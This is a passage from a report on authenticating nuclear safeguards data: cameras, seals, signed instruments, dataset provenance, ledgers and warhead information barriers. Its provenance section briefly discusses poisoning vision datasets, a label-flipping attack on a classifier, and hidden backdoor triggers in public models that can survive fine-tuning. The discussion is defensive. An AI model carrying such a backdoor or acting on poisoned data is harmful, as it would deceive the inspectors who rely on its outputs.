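Installing several cameras within view of one another is a partial defense against someone placing a photograph in front of a lens, because anyone approaching one camera appears on another. In 2011, the IAEA was also developing a laser range finder that could be attached to its cameras. It could help distinguish a photograph, which is flat and close to the lens, from a real hall, where objects are at many different distances.

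Researchers at Sandia tried using camera equipment to project spots of light into the room in a way that an adversary can't predict. In Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, the equipment can vary the colour, brightness, timing and position of the spots, and software checks that they appear in the picture. The software finds them by subtracting a frame without the light from a frame with it, so the spots can be too faint for a person to notice.

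If the projector chose at random from four colours and eight positions for each frame, a recording prepared in advance would have a 1 in 32 chance of showing the right spot in any one frame, and about a 1 in 33,000 chance of doing so in three frames in a row. A clock on the wall would be much less useful, because the host can set it to any time.

The researchers developed this idea for hot cells, shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. Radiation there can damage a camera, so they used mirrors to carry the picture to a camera at a safe distance. The mirrors give an adversary more places to insert a false picture. Baldwin, Sweatt and Thomas, in *Standoff Video Surveillance for High Radiation Applications*, distinguish between checking that nobody has interfered with the light path and checking the scene. Checking the scene is also useful for ordinary cameras.

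In a laboratory test, the team pointed the mirrors at a toolbox and reflected its image to a safeguards camera about 2 m away. They could see a projected blue spot with the naked eye even in a brightly lit room. Slides by Baldwin and colleagues show that the spot stood out clearly after subtraction. The team had not yet automated the detection or synchronised the light with the camera.

The test showed that a camera can record the light, but it did not rule out that an adversary could imitate it. An adversary who could detect each spot and react quickly would be a more serious threat than one with a photograph. The researchers suggest making the check harder to imitate by using shadows and reflections, which depend on the real shape of the room. Even a perfect check would confirm only that the scene is live, and someone could still have staged it.

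### Analogue cables, camera fingerprints and radiation detectors

In places too radioactive or cramped for a camera that signs its own pictures, the IAEA has to use an analogue camera. Its unsigned signal travels along a cable that someone could tap or replace. Simlinger (2014), in *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data*, reports that the agency began testing a commercial chip in 2013 that detects changes in wiring as they happen. The chip could save the cost of enclosing cables in specially made tamper-indicating pipes.

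The agency also investigated whether it could recognise a camera from its pictures. The pixels in a sensor respond slightly differently to light, which leaves a faint pattern in every frame. For example, the pattern might change each pixel by about 1 unit of brightness, while random noise changes it by 5. If an analyst removes the visible scene from 100 frames and averages what is left, the noise falls to about 0.5 units and the pattern begins to stand out. The analyst can then look for the same pattern in later pictures.

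Simlinger describes preliminary tests with the IAEA's new cameras and commercial forensic software as promising, but the method had not yet been fully tested. It is better suited to detecting a swapped camera or an inserted video than a photograph placed in front of the lens, because the genuine sensor would add its usual pattern to an image of the photograph.

Radiation detectors need a different test because a signed reading may come from a detector that someone has altered. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists two papers, from December 2025 and January 2026, on detecting tampering by *differential fuzz testing*. In this method, researchers give two systems many varied inputs, including unusual ones, and compare the responses. An altered detector that behaves normally with ordinary sources might respond differently to an input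 that the person who altered it did not anticipate.

### Signed copies from an operator's instruments

Inspectors could avoid installing some of their own equipment if they could trust the operator's. At one plutonium plant, the IAEA shares the operator's network of 142 neutron detectors, with added measures to authenticate the results. Sandia developed a more general solution, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), a small box that fits into the cable between an instrument and the operator's computer.

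*EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) describes a box that passes the operator's signal through unchanged while a circuit copies it. The box timestamps the copy, signs and encrypts it, and sends it to the inspectors' computer. Electrical isolation prevents anything from flowing back, so a fault or a hacker on the inspectors' side should not be able to disturb the plant.

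Sandia and Euratom tested two of these boxes at the Springfields fuel factory in Britain, as described in Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*. They connected one to a barcode scanner and the other to a scale at the point where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. Over nine months, the boxes copied 698 barcode scans and 663 weighings, all of which matched the operator's records. Euratom considered the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with its work.

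No errors occurred in 1,361 events, so the true error rate is probably below about 0.2%. Inspectors could also use the two boxes to compare the streams. For example, there were 35 more scans than weighings, and inspectors could look for the reason, such as a cylinder that someone had scanned twice or not weighed.

But the trial took place at a cooperative factory and tested only whether the box copied data accurately, so it didn't measure resistance to deception. The box signs whatever arrives on the cable, so it would validly sign a reading from a miscalibrated scale. Inspectors would still need to check the scale with a known weight and, as in the earlier example with three meters, authenticate enough instruments to expose a false reading from the unauthenticated ones.

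The trial also revealed weaknesses in the box. Its clock reset when the power failed. It could not detect whether someone had disconnected the operator's cable or was sending data along unused wires, and it had no tamper-indicating enclosure for its keys. By 2016, Sandia had a new version with a clock accurate to within about three minutes a year, sensors for the cable, and a circuit that destroys the keys within about 50 microseconds of detecting tampering. The added protection raised the cost of a prototype from about $270 to about $370 in batches of ten.

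### How seals performed against attackers

Inspectors put seals on containers of nuclear material and on their own equipment. The traditional IAEA seal is two small metal caps that snap together over the ends of a wire. Inspectors photograph the scratches and solder marks inside the caps before use. To check the seal, they cut the wire and send the seal to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the photograph.

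In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States examined 79 seals without electronics and found quick, low-tech ways to defeat every one. Defeating a seal means opening it and then restoring or replacing it without detection, so just breaking it, which is easy, doesn't count.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* describes a later assessment of more types, in which a team carried out 393 successful attacks on 244 types of mechanical and electronic seals. About 19% of the types, or some 46, had a role in nuclear safeguards. A single practised person carried out each attack with low-tech methods. The team reported in 2007 that it had not yet seen a seal, including those used for nuclear safeguards, that took a sophisticated attacker to defeat.

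Expensive seals were not much harder to defeat than cheap ones. Prices differed by a factor of up to 10,000, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the average defeat time. Cost accounted for about 1% of the variation in defeat time (r = 0.10). An inspectorate therefore can't judge a seal by its price or its electronics and has to test it.

The researchers also found that 60% of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, and another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more expensive. Most of the simple ones involved changing how people install and inspect seals, not the seals themselves. Inspectors need hands-on training and should see examples of defeated seals, because careful inspection is of little use if they don't know which signs to look for. *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (Johnston, 2001)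 likewise concluded that most seals were highly vulnerable but that better design or use could change this.

These results are serious, but they don't show that a state could defeat the same seals in a monitored facility. The attackers worked on seals in isolation, whereas a cask hall may also have cameras and a second type of seal. A state would also have to succeed on the actual seal, where one visible mistake could expose it. But a state has more time, money and expertise than one person with simple tools. The research group moved from Los Alamos to Argonne, so the larger set of results probably includes the smaller one, and the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

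### Replies from users and makers

Neither the IAEA nor the seal makers appear to have published a direct rebuttal, but the IAEA handbook explains how the agency deals with such weaknesses. An independent organisation assesses every authorised sealing system for vulnerabilities, and the IAEA assesses its unattended monitoring systems in a similar way. Where material is hard to reach, the agency often covers a diversion route with two devices that work differently, such as two types of seal or a seal and a camera. According to an IAEA bulletin, the agency used about 2,000 fibre-optic seals a year, typically together with metal cap seals.

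Adding a second device helps little if one skill or one moment of access is enough to defeat both. But if the two results are independent, and inspectors would miss tampering with each device half the time, they would miss it on both a quarter of the time.

Johnston and colleagues complained in 2007 that few people were seriously interested in better seals and that most security programmes would not pay for the extra training. Sandia researchers, by contrast, say the IAEA had asked for a better seal for years. But a metal seal in use since the 1960s was still the agency's standard in 2022.

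### Newer seals

Johnston's team proposed an *anti-evidence seal*. A conventional seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives an adversary time to repair or replace the seal. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret number when inspectors install it and erases the number if someone tampers with it. A counterfeit would be useless without the number. The team believes such seals would be much more reliable but not perfect, since they still have to detect the tampering.

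The IAEA's electronic seal sends pulses of light through a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second and records every opening of the loop. If someone opens the seal's housing, the seal erases the keys it uses to sign and encrypt its data. An emergency battery lets it do this even if the main power fails.

For most other purposes, the IAEA plans to use a new seal made of aluminium and polycarbonate. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, inspectors take three photographs when they attach the seal and compare them with new ones at a later visit. They can therefore check for tampering on the spot, while they can still question staff and examine the room. Checking seals on site also saves a lot of shipping and laboratory work, since the agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021. The new seal was in pilot use in October 2022, with wider deployment planned from 2023.

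Checking seals in the field makes the reading device a more attractive target for tampering, because someone who could alter its stored photographs might be able to pass off a replacement seal as the original. The IAEA sends copies of the photographs to headquarters, so it has a second set to compare.

*Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin et al., 2023) describes a Sandia prototype seal that shows damage without a reading device. The seal is 3 cm wide and contains a material that permanently turns black when exposed to air. If someone cuts the body open or pulls out the wire, an inspector should be able to see the change at a glance.

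The hard part is keeping air out of an intact seal. In early tests, air entered through a plug without an epoxy coating, and the team suspected that it could also travel along the wire. A leaking seal would look tampered with, which would cause false alarms and let a host blame a leak for a real alarm. In May 2023, the researchers were still working on the plug and on a way to hold the wire against a 30 kg pull.

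Even a good seal protects only a container's opening, so someone might cut through the wall instead and weld it shut again. The IAEA handbook describes a laser system that maps dents, cracks and corrosion on a container and compares the result with an earlier map. A similar system identifies individual uranium cylinders by tiny irregularities in their surfaces, which makes it harder to substitute a look-alike. The agency transports samples to the laboratory in plastic containers that have a unique swirl pattern and that staff have to cut open.

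*Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where operators would ship casks roughly every day for decades. Sending an inspector to attach and remove every seal would be a heavy burden on the IAEA. The agency already allows operators to attach its electronic seals if inspectors check them before removal. If operators also checked and removed the seals, the seals would have to give trustworthy results even when handled by the party they are meant to monitor.

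### The software inside safeguards equipment

A signature identifies the device that sent the data but doesn't show whether the device's software has been altered. If someone altered the software that runs before the signing step, a camera could sign false pictures with its own key while its enclosure stayed intact, so testing only the enclosure could miss the tampering.

The US government sponsored a one-year study by Sandia and Idaho National Laboratories to evaluate the vulnerability of safeguards equipment to computer attacks and recommend ways to reduce the risks. Smartt, Anderson and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity Assessment Methodology for International Safeguards* that newer equipment includes features such as Bluetooth and GPS, which give attackers routes that did not exist in older devices. The IAEA had published guidance on protecting nuclear facilities from computer attacks,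 but that guidance did not specifically address safeguards equipment.

Earlier independent assessments examined one part of the system, the encrypted connections that carry data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. According to the IAEA handbook, they found that these connections appeared to be properly configured at the sites examined. A secure connection protects data in transit, but it can also carry false data from a compromised device.

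Equipment used for a decade or more also needs software updates. Sandia National Laboratories noted in 2013 that many systems still used outdated cryptography or keys that were too short. Updates can correct this, but an intruder could also use them to tamper with a device, so it should install only updates with a valid signature from the inspectorate. An insider with access to the signing key could still alter many cameras at once without opening any of them.

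## Provenance checks for datasets, models and outside imagery

A camera's signature covers a frame exactly as it was recorded. Before anyone trains a model on the frame, software usually crops or shrinks it, which creates a new file that the signature doesn't match. An analyst then adds a label, which the signature doesn't cover either. The labelled frame may pass through several computers before training, and someone could alter it on any of them. To detect such changes, an inspectorate needs a record of where each file came from and who has handled it.

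### Committing to a dataset

An inspectorate could protect a finished dataset by hashing every file and signing the list of hashes. A *Merkle tree* reduces that list to a single hash, the root, by repeatedly hashing the hashes together in pairs. Signing the root commits the inspectorate to the whole dataset, because changing any file would change the root.

Suppose a dataset has four frames, each labeled 1 if a cask is moving and 0 if not. For each frame, software in this toy version adds the frame's number, twice its label and three times the hash of its image file, then keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

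| Frame | Label | Hash of image file | Hash of the whole entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 61 |
| 2 | 1 | 35 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 14 | 45 |
| 4 | 1 | 50 | 59 |

The software then combines the entries in pairs by adding the first hash to twice the second, again keeping the remainder:

frames 1 and 2: (61 + 2×12) mod 97 = 85

frames 3 and 4: (45 + 2×59) mod 97 = 66

root: (85 + 2×66) mod 97 = 23

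The inspectorate signs the number 23 together with the date. If someone later changes the label of frame 2 from 1 to 0, that entry's hash drops from 12 to 10, the hash for frames 1 and 2 drops from 85 to 81, and the root becomes 19. The training software stops because 19 does not match the signed root. If the inspectorate kept the original tree, it can also find the altered frame. The 66 still matches, so the change must be in frame 1 or 2. Frame 1 still gives 61, so the altered frame is frame 2.

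The inspectorate can also use the tree to prove that one frame is unchanged without revealing the others. For frame 2, it shows the frame, its label, and the numbers 61 and 66. Anyone can then calculate 12, 85 and finally 23. For a million frames, the proof would need only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

In the toy version, a forger could easily alter a second frame to bring the root back to 23. Real systems use a hash such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this. But an insider with the signing key could still alter the dataset and sign a new root. To guard against this, the inspectorate can give copies of the original root to several outside parties. It can share the root because the root reveals practically nothing about the pictures.

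Hashes would also block one way of poisoning public datasets. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, so whoever later controls an address can change the picture that users download. In 2023, a team led by Nicholas Carlini reported that about $60 would have bought enough expired web domains to replace 0.01% of the pictures in a collection of 400 million. Users who checked each download against a hash from the original list would notice the replacement, but they would also reject harmless copies that a website had resized or compressed.

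### A signed training process

Dahme, who attacked a sound classifier with 48 false labels, also proposes a defence that covers the whole training process. It protects the recordings, labels, file list, images made from the sound, split into training and test sets, and finished model. Software signs the output of each stage and checks the signature before the next stage begins.

Each recording's entry in the Merkle tree is

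SHA-256(identifier ∥ label ∥ hash of recording ∥ hash of picture)

where ∥ means joining the items end to end. Because the entry covers both the recording and the picture, an auditor can repeat the conversion and check that it gives the same result. An inspectorate could link cropped surveillance frames to their signed originals in the same way.

A forger with a large quantum computer could work out the private keys behind today's common signatures and create false records that appear to be years old. Dahme therefore chose ML-DSA-65, part of a signature standard that the US standards agency NIST published in 2024 to resist such computers. That resistance matters for nuclear records that have to stay credible for decades. Copies of the root held by outside parties would also expose a backdated forgery, whatever signature it carried.

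Dahme wrote code for only part of this defence, the Merkle check, which stops training if the list of labels has changed. Dahme presents the complete process as a proposal and reports no tests of it. The paper's ratings of which controls would catch which attacks are judgements, and at least one is doubtful. Dahme says hashes of the image files would detect flipped labels, but flipping a label doesn't change the image.

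Dahme also concludes that only cryptographic controls are reliable against these attacks. That conclusion is too strong, because the class-by-class accuracy check suggested earlier needs no signatures. Signatures also would not have exposed the false labels if the culprit had changed them before signing.

It would help if the European surveillance tool recorded which labels people entered and which ones software copied to similar frames. An investigator who found a false label could then trace it to the original entry and find every other frame that received it.

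### Signing the model

An inspectorate can protect a trained model by hashing its weights file and signing that hash together with the dataset's root, the version of the training software and the hash of the general model that training started from. Field computers can then reject any other file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in 2025.

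A publisher's signature on a public vision model shows that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it, but not that the model is free of backdoors. El-Khatib and Madani (2026), in *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, a paper on the operation of nuclear plants, warn that even a customised, closed model depends on the integrity of the public model it was built from. They think fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a hidden trigger, so they recommend auditing models and testing them with adversarial inputs as well as checking their provenance. The experiments described earlier only partly support their view of fine-tuning, because retraining every layer removed one backdoor completely, while another became active during fine-tuning.

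An inspectorate can check a model more thoroughly if it trained the model itself. An auditor retrains the model from the signed dataset and compares the result with the one in use. Two runs may differ slightly even without tampering, because computers round numbers differently, so the auditor should compare the models' outputs on test images as well as their weights. Retraining is realistic for the small classifier that the European tool trains for each camera, but not for the general vision model, because the inspectorate may not have that model's original training data.

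### Signed histories for outside images

An inspectorate can choose how to protect its own dataset, but for outside images it depends on whatever protection the maker added. C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for attaching a signed history to an image. The history contains a hash of the image and can include the capture time, the device and any edits. Editing software can add a new signed entry that refers to the earlier ones.

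A valid provenance history proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file, but not that the picture is genuine. In 2025, a user found a way to make Nikon's Z6III camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its image authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

Anyone can strip the provenance record from a file, and a screenshot does not preserve it. A missing record is therefore suspicious only if the supplier signs every image it sells.

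The standard would suit satellite images, which companies correct, sharpen and crop before delivery. But if a company signs only the finished product, the signature doesn't verify the earlier steps. For example, the Dutch company that sold a doctored image of Volkel Air Base could have validly signed it.

It is unclear which satellite companies were attaching C2PA histories to their images in 2026. An inspectorate that buys directly from a company could get similar assurance by requiring an ordinary digital signature on every file. C2PA adds more when an image passes through resellers or is edited by several people.

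### Watermarks and forensic detectors

An *invisible watermark* is part of the picture itself, so it may survive a screenshot. In a simple version, an image generator brightens or darkens each of 10,000 pixels by one brightness level, following a secret pattern. The detector adds up how far each pixel differs from its surroundings, counting a difference as positive if it agrees with the pattern and negative if it does not. The watermark adds 10,000 to the total. If ordinary detail varies by about 20 levels per pixel, it typically shifts the total by about 2,000 in either direction, so the watermark stands out by five standard deviations.

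If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its area, the watermark contributes 2,500 and the ordinary detail about 1,000, so the watermark stands out by only 2.5 standard deviations. A detector that required four standard deviations, to keep false alarms to about one in 30,000, would usually miss it. Google's SynthID uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but its detector also gets less evidence from small or heavily compressed pictures.

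As the Google Earth episode showed, a SynthID watermark is strong evidence that AI was used, but its absence proves little. The Federation of American Scientists objects that casual viewers won't check for the watermark, but this matters less to an inspectorate, which could routinely check every incoming image.

A satellite company could add its own watermark to genuine images, which would help identify them after someone had stripped their signed provenance records. It is unclear whether any major supplier used such watermarks in 2026.

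A watermark can also help discredit a genuine image. A state exposed by a satellite image could use an AI tool that watermarks its output to make a trivial change to the image, then publish the result and present the watermark as proof that the original was fake. The inspectorate could respond by producing the supplier's signed original.

*Forensic detectors* look for statistical traces of editing or AI generation, so they work without help from the image's maker or supplier. They give a probability rather than proof, and when fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag far more genuine images than fakes. Suppose one image in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but also flags 5% of genuine images. Among 100,000 images, it would flag 90 fakes and 4,995 genuine ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Detectors are therefore better for choosing which images an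 analyst should examine than for deciding whether an image is real.

### Trials of shared ledgers

Several research groups have tried to protect safeguards records with a *distributed ledger*, of which a blockchain is the best-known type. Each participant keeps a copy of the records, and every new block of entries contains the hash of the previous block. Changing an old entry would break the chain of hashes, and the altered copy would no longer match the others.

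The Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* describes SLAFKA, a distributed-ledger prototype launched in March 2020. The center, an American research organisation, developed it with Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, and the University of New South Wales. SLAFKA simulates Finland's nuclear material accounting with two fictional power companies, a fuel repository and three regulators. The regulators can see all the material, but operators can see only what they hold or are about to receive.

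When one operator ships material to another, the recipient can accept it but cannot change its recorded contents. The recipient has to enter any difference in weight as a separate remeasurement, so both figures stay on record. If a regulator has marked a batch as verified, any later transaction cancels the mark.

SLAFKA showed that a ledger can handle nuclear accounts, but its developers did not design it to be secure. They also left out rules for participants to approve one another's entries, so each computer approved its own and could in theory have entered an invalid transaction. The trial therefore did not test mutual checking, the main reason to use a ledger.

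Finland's existing system also had weaknesses that could be fixed more simply. At the time, operators sent reports to the European Commission by unencrypted email, and the different inspectorates did not compare the balances in their databases.

Pattengale and Farley (2019), in *Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum*, tested a distributed ledger for tracking cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. About 100,000 such cylinders are in use worldwide, and a missing one may go unnoticed for several weeks. On a simulated network, the ledger recorded 75,000 shipments and receipts, about six months' worth, without difficulty.

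Pattengale and Farley write that a standard database could do essentially everything their ledger does. They think the ledger's main value is making it harder for facilities to manipulate shared records to hide a diversion. Companies worry that shipping records might reveal commercial secrets. Pattengale and Farley suggest that a company could publish encrypted details with a signed statement that a shipment has taken place, then reveal the details if inspectors need to investigate, an approach that would also work with an ordinary database.

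They also hoped to link their ledger to TradeLens, Maersk and IBM's ledger for the shipping industry. In 2022, the two companies announced they would close it because they had not achieved full cooperation across the industry. A safeguards ledger would face a similar problem if important states or companies refused to join.

*Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes work on matching reports of shipments with reports of receipts. IAEA software could match 95% of reports on domestic transfers but only 25% of those on foreign transfers, and analysts matched the rest by hand. The researchers found that a ledger could match reports immediately and score each match to help inspectors decide where to look. Ordinary workflow software could do both, and only the tamper-evident record of the IAEA's matching depended on a ledger.

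The prototype used simulated reports, and its software did not let two people on different computers make entries in the same ledger independently. It therefore could not test how the ledger would work between parties that distrust each other. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Exploratory study on potential safeguards applications for shared ledger technology* (2017), Frazar, Jarman and colleagues had suggested that modern databases might be at least as good as ledgers for efficient reporting. They saw the distinctive benefit of ledgers as greater transparency without loss of confidentiality.

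None of these trials compared a ledger's security with that of an ordinary signed database. The IAEA could get much of the same protection by keeping one database, computing its Merkle root every day and sending the root to all member states. If anyone later altered an old record, it would no longer match the roots the states had kept. States would still have to compare their roots with each other, in case the agency had sent them different ones.

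A ledger automates that comparison and can make it harder for one party to leave out another's entry, so it is most useful where states distrust the inspectorate. But it requires participants to agree on common rules and keep a network of computers running.

### When the first entry is false

The main objection to all these records is that they can preserve false entries as well as true ones. A STUK official hoped that a blockchain would let authorities verify that data was "correct and unchanged", but a ledger can show only that it is unchanged. If an operator records 2 kg of plutonium in a container that holds 1 kg, the other participants can check that the entry agrees with earlier ones, but not how much plutonium is in the container.

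Good provenance records narrow down when false data could have entered a dataset and who could have introduced it. Suppose a camera signs a frame on 3 March, an analyst labels it and signs the label on 10 March, and the inspectorate gives the dataset's root to outside parties on 12 March. In June, a reviewer notices that the frame shows a moving cask but is labeled "nothing happening".

If the dataset still matches the root, nobody has changed the label since 12 March. If the analyst's signature is valid, someone used the analyst's key to sign the false label. Investigators still have to find out whether the analyst made a mistake, lied or lost control of the key, but they can rule out everyone who handled the dataset later. Without these records, they would have to suspect anyone who had access to the dataset between March and June.

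Committing to records early also prevents a dishonest operator from adjusting them later. In the earlier example, inspectors remeasured 40 of 200 containers. If the operator could edit its records after learning which 40 they chose, it could correct any false entries among them and move the shortfall to the other 160. If it had committed to all 200 records before the draw, it could not do this without changing the root.

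This defence works only while inspectors can still remeasure the material. Nuclear News' *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026) reports that STUK has favourably assessed Finland's underground spent-fuel repository. The repository was one of the reasons for developing SLAFKA. Operators expect to keep burying fuel there for about a century, more than 400 m down, where inspectors will not be able to measure it again. A ledger could protect the records from later changes, but a false entry that inspectors missed before burial could remain in them permanently.

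## Designs for monitoring equipment that neither side fully trusts

Signatures and ledgers protect a measurement only after an instrument has made it. Inspectors can usually test the instrument themselves, but this is much harder when it will measure a nuclear warhead. A warhead's radiation can reveal how much plutonium or uranium it contains and how the parts fit together, which its owner wants to keep secret. The owner therefore wants to examine any instrument that comes near the warhead, but inspectors then want to examine it themselves in case the owner has tampered with it.

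### Two demands on one instrument

Arms control specialists use *certification* to mean the host's check that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and won't release secrets. *Authentication* is the inspectors' check that the equipment works as designed and reports real measurements. It is broader than data authentication, which doesn't test the instrument itself.

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that each side wants to be the last to handle the equipment. If the host had it last, it could add a switch that produces a false "yes", while inspectors could use the same opportunity to add a recorder that stores the secret data.

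Many protections help one side but disadvantage the other. The IAEA's camera keeps its secret keys in a sealed core, which reassures inspectors but is hard for a host to check, as Iran's allegation about IAEA cameras showed. A host could protect its secrets by wiping an instrument's memory after every measurement and never letting the instrument leave the site, but this might also destroy evidence that someone had rigged it. MacArthur and colleagues therefore want equipment that contains no secret keys and no "black boxes" supplied by either side.

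The host requires total confidence in the equipment, while inspectors require only "appropriate" confidence. The difference makes sense because a host can't take back a leaked weapon design, whereas inspectors can often repeat a doubtful measurement. In practice, either side can veto an equipment design.

### Information barriers and hidden switches

An *information barrier* measures a secret object but releases only an agreed answer, such as a green light for "yes" and a red light for "no". Some barriers check *attributes*, which are agreed properties such as a minimum amount of plutonium. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) notes that once the two sides agree on the thresholds, the host knows exactly what it can remove undetected. If the minimum were 2 kg, for example, the host could take 1 kg from an object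 containing 3 kg and still get a green light.

Other barriers compare an object's radiation with a *template*, a measurement of a reference warhead. This makes it harder to remove material unnoticed, but the reference warhead has to be genuine, and the stored template is secret.

Either kind of barrier could contain a hidden function. Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes the physicist Alexander Glaser's warning that a host who controls the weapon, the machine and the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) defines authentication to include assurance that no hidden function exists.

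Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a hidden trigger. Suppose an information barrier has four buttons, and a rigged copy shows green after a particular sequence of ten presses. There are about a million possible sequences, so inspectors who tried 1,000 of them would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the right one. They also need to examine how the device works internally.

In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (2019), Brotz proposes checking at every stage of development that the equipment has the agreed functions and no others. The two sides first agree on a complete list of functions. They then compare the circuit diagram with the list, the board's layout with the diagram, and the finished board with the layout. To check that a program is an exact copy, they can compare hashes. Comparing a program's readable source code with the machine code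 that runs on the device is harder, because the two look completely different. Brotz writes that many of the tools for such comparisons are still being researched or don't exist. Researchers could test the tools by planting known changes in a design and counting how many the tools find.

Early barriers were so complicated that this was a large task. One American prototype, developed for a joint project with Russia and the IAEA, used five computers, and a later one ran Windows XP. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed these efforts and concluded that no barrier had satisfied both sides after thirty years of work.

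### Random selection among identical copies

MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design an instrument together and that the host certify several identical copies. Inspectors then pick one copy at random to measure the warhead and another to take home, where they can examine it however they like. The copy they take home has never been near a warhead, so it holds no secrets. The two sides test the copy chosen for the measurement together before using it, and keep any remaining copies under joint seal as spares.

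Suppose the host presents ten copies and has rigged five. The host succeeds only if the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home a sound one, a probability of 5/10 × 5/9, or 28%. Rigging more or fewer copies would lower that figure. The inspectors also have a 50% chance of taking home a rigged copy, which would be physical evidence of cheating. If they took home two copies, the host's best chance would be 17.5%, with three copies rigged. These figures assume that the inspectors always recognise a rigged copy when they examine it.

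The method also works only if nobody alters the chosen copy after the draw, so both sides have to guard every copy throughout. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can be cumbersome and expensive. They discussed using the method in a planned American barrier, but according to Kütt and Glaser, nobody built a prototype of it.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics simple enough for both sides to understand. They built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with a 6502 processor from the 1970s. The processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and hobbyists have mapped its complete circuit. Its designers could hardly have planned to rig a warhead inspection decades later. It is also so slow that extra software would be hard to hide. The barrier's own program is about 4,000 bytes, short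 enough for a specialist to check line by line.

The barrier sorts gamma rays by energy into 12 ranges and compares the counts with a template. The measure of difference is

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

where M is the measured count in a range, T is the template's count, and the sum runs over all the ranges. In a toy version with three ranges, the template might have counts of 500, 300 and 200. An object with counts of 510, 290 and 200 gives χ² = 0.5, a difference that chance could easily explain. One with 450, 350 and 200 gives 13.3. If the two sides had set the limit at 10, the barrier would accept the first object and reject the second.

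Kütt and Glaser tested the barrier with small radioactive sources instead of a warhead. The reference was cobalt-60, and the fake was the same cobalt with a little caesium-137 added. They measured each 150 times, and the χ² values fell into two clearly separate groups. A measurement would take two to three minutes at the count rate they expect in a real inspection, so the old processor was powerful enough. Nobody tried to deceive the barrier during the test.

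Kütt and Glaser designed two new circuit cards to work with the old electronics and published the plans, but one card uses a ready-made power module whose contents are harder to check. A manufacturer still makes the 6502, so inspectors would also need to confirm that a supposedly old chip is what it appears to be. Kütt and Glaser plan to study ways to do this, such as comparing X-ray images of the chip with the known circuit. They are also considering storing the program and the template on punched cards, which people can read without trusting a memory chip.

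### Measurements that never record the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston want to avoid recording secret data at all. They adapt a *zero-knowledge protocol*, a cryptographic procedure that proves a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts both. If each bag held 40 marbles and each bucket 873, he counts 913 twice and learns only that the bags match.

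For warheads, the host would shine neutrons through each object onto a set of detectors, which it would have secretly preloaded with a "negative" of the reference warhead. If 600 neutrons would register at one detector behind the reference, the host would preload that detector with 400 counts, so that a genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,000. It would preload every other detector to reach about the same total, whatever the warhead's design. A fake that lets 700 neutrons through to the first detector would bring its total to 1,100, about three standard deviations too high.

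The host could cheat by preloading 300 counts to match the fake. To prevent this, inspectors randomly choose which preloaded set goes with the reference and which with the tested object. If they swap the sets, the totals no longer match, at 900 and 1,100. A cheating host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round but only about 3% over five, which fits the 95% confidence after five rounds that Glaser and Goldston (2015) give in a presentation.

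The 2012 paper reported only computer simulations, in which the method detected the removal of 800 g of plutonium from a simplified weapon core. A fuller version in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), also relied on calculations.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, ran an experiment with seven detectors without electronics, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Steel and aluminium cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead. When the pattern of cubes matched the reference, the bubble counts varied randomly around the expected total of 1,191, as they should if the inspector learns nothing. The method clearly detected a reversed pattern and an added or missing steel cube. The result was less clear when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, because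 a matching object would produce a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time. The researchers suggest a stricter test or repeated measurements for such cases.

They also calculated a cheating host's chance of escaping detection with ten objects, nine of them fake. The host would prepare nine preloads to match the fakes and one to match the genuine reference. The reference has a 1 in 10 chance of getting its own preload. If the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's chance of escaping is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. More rounds would reduce that chance.

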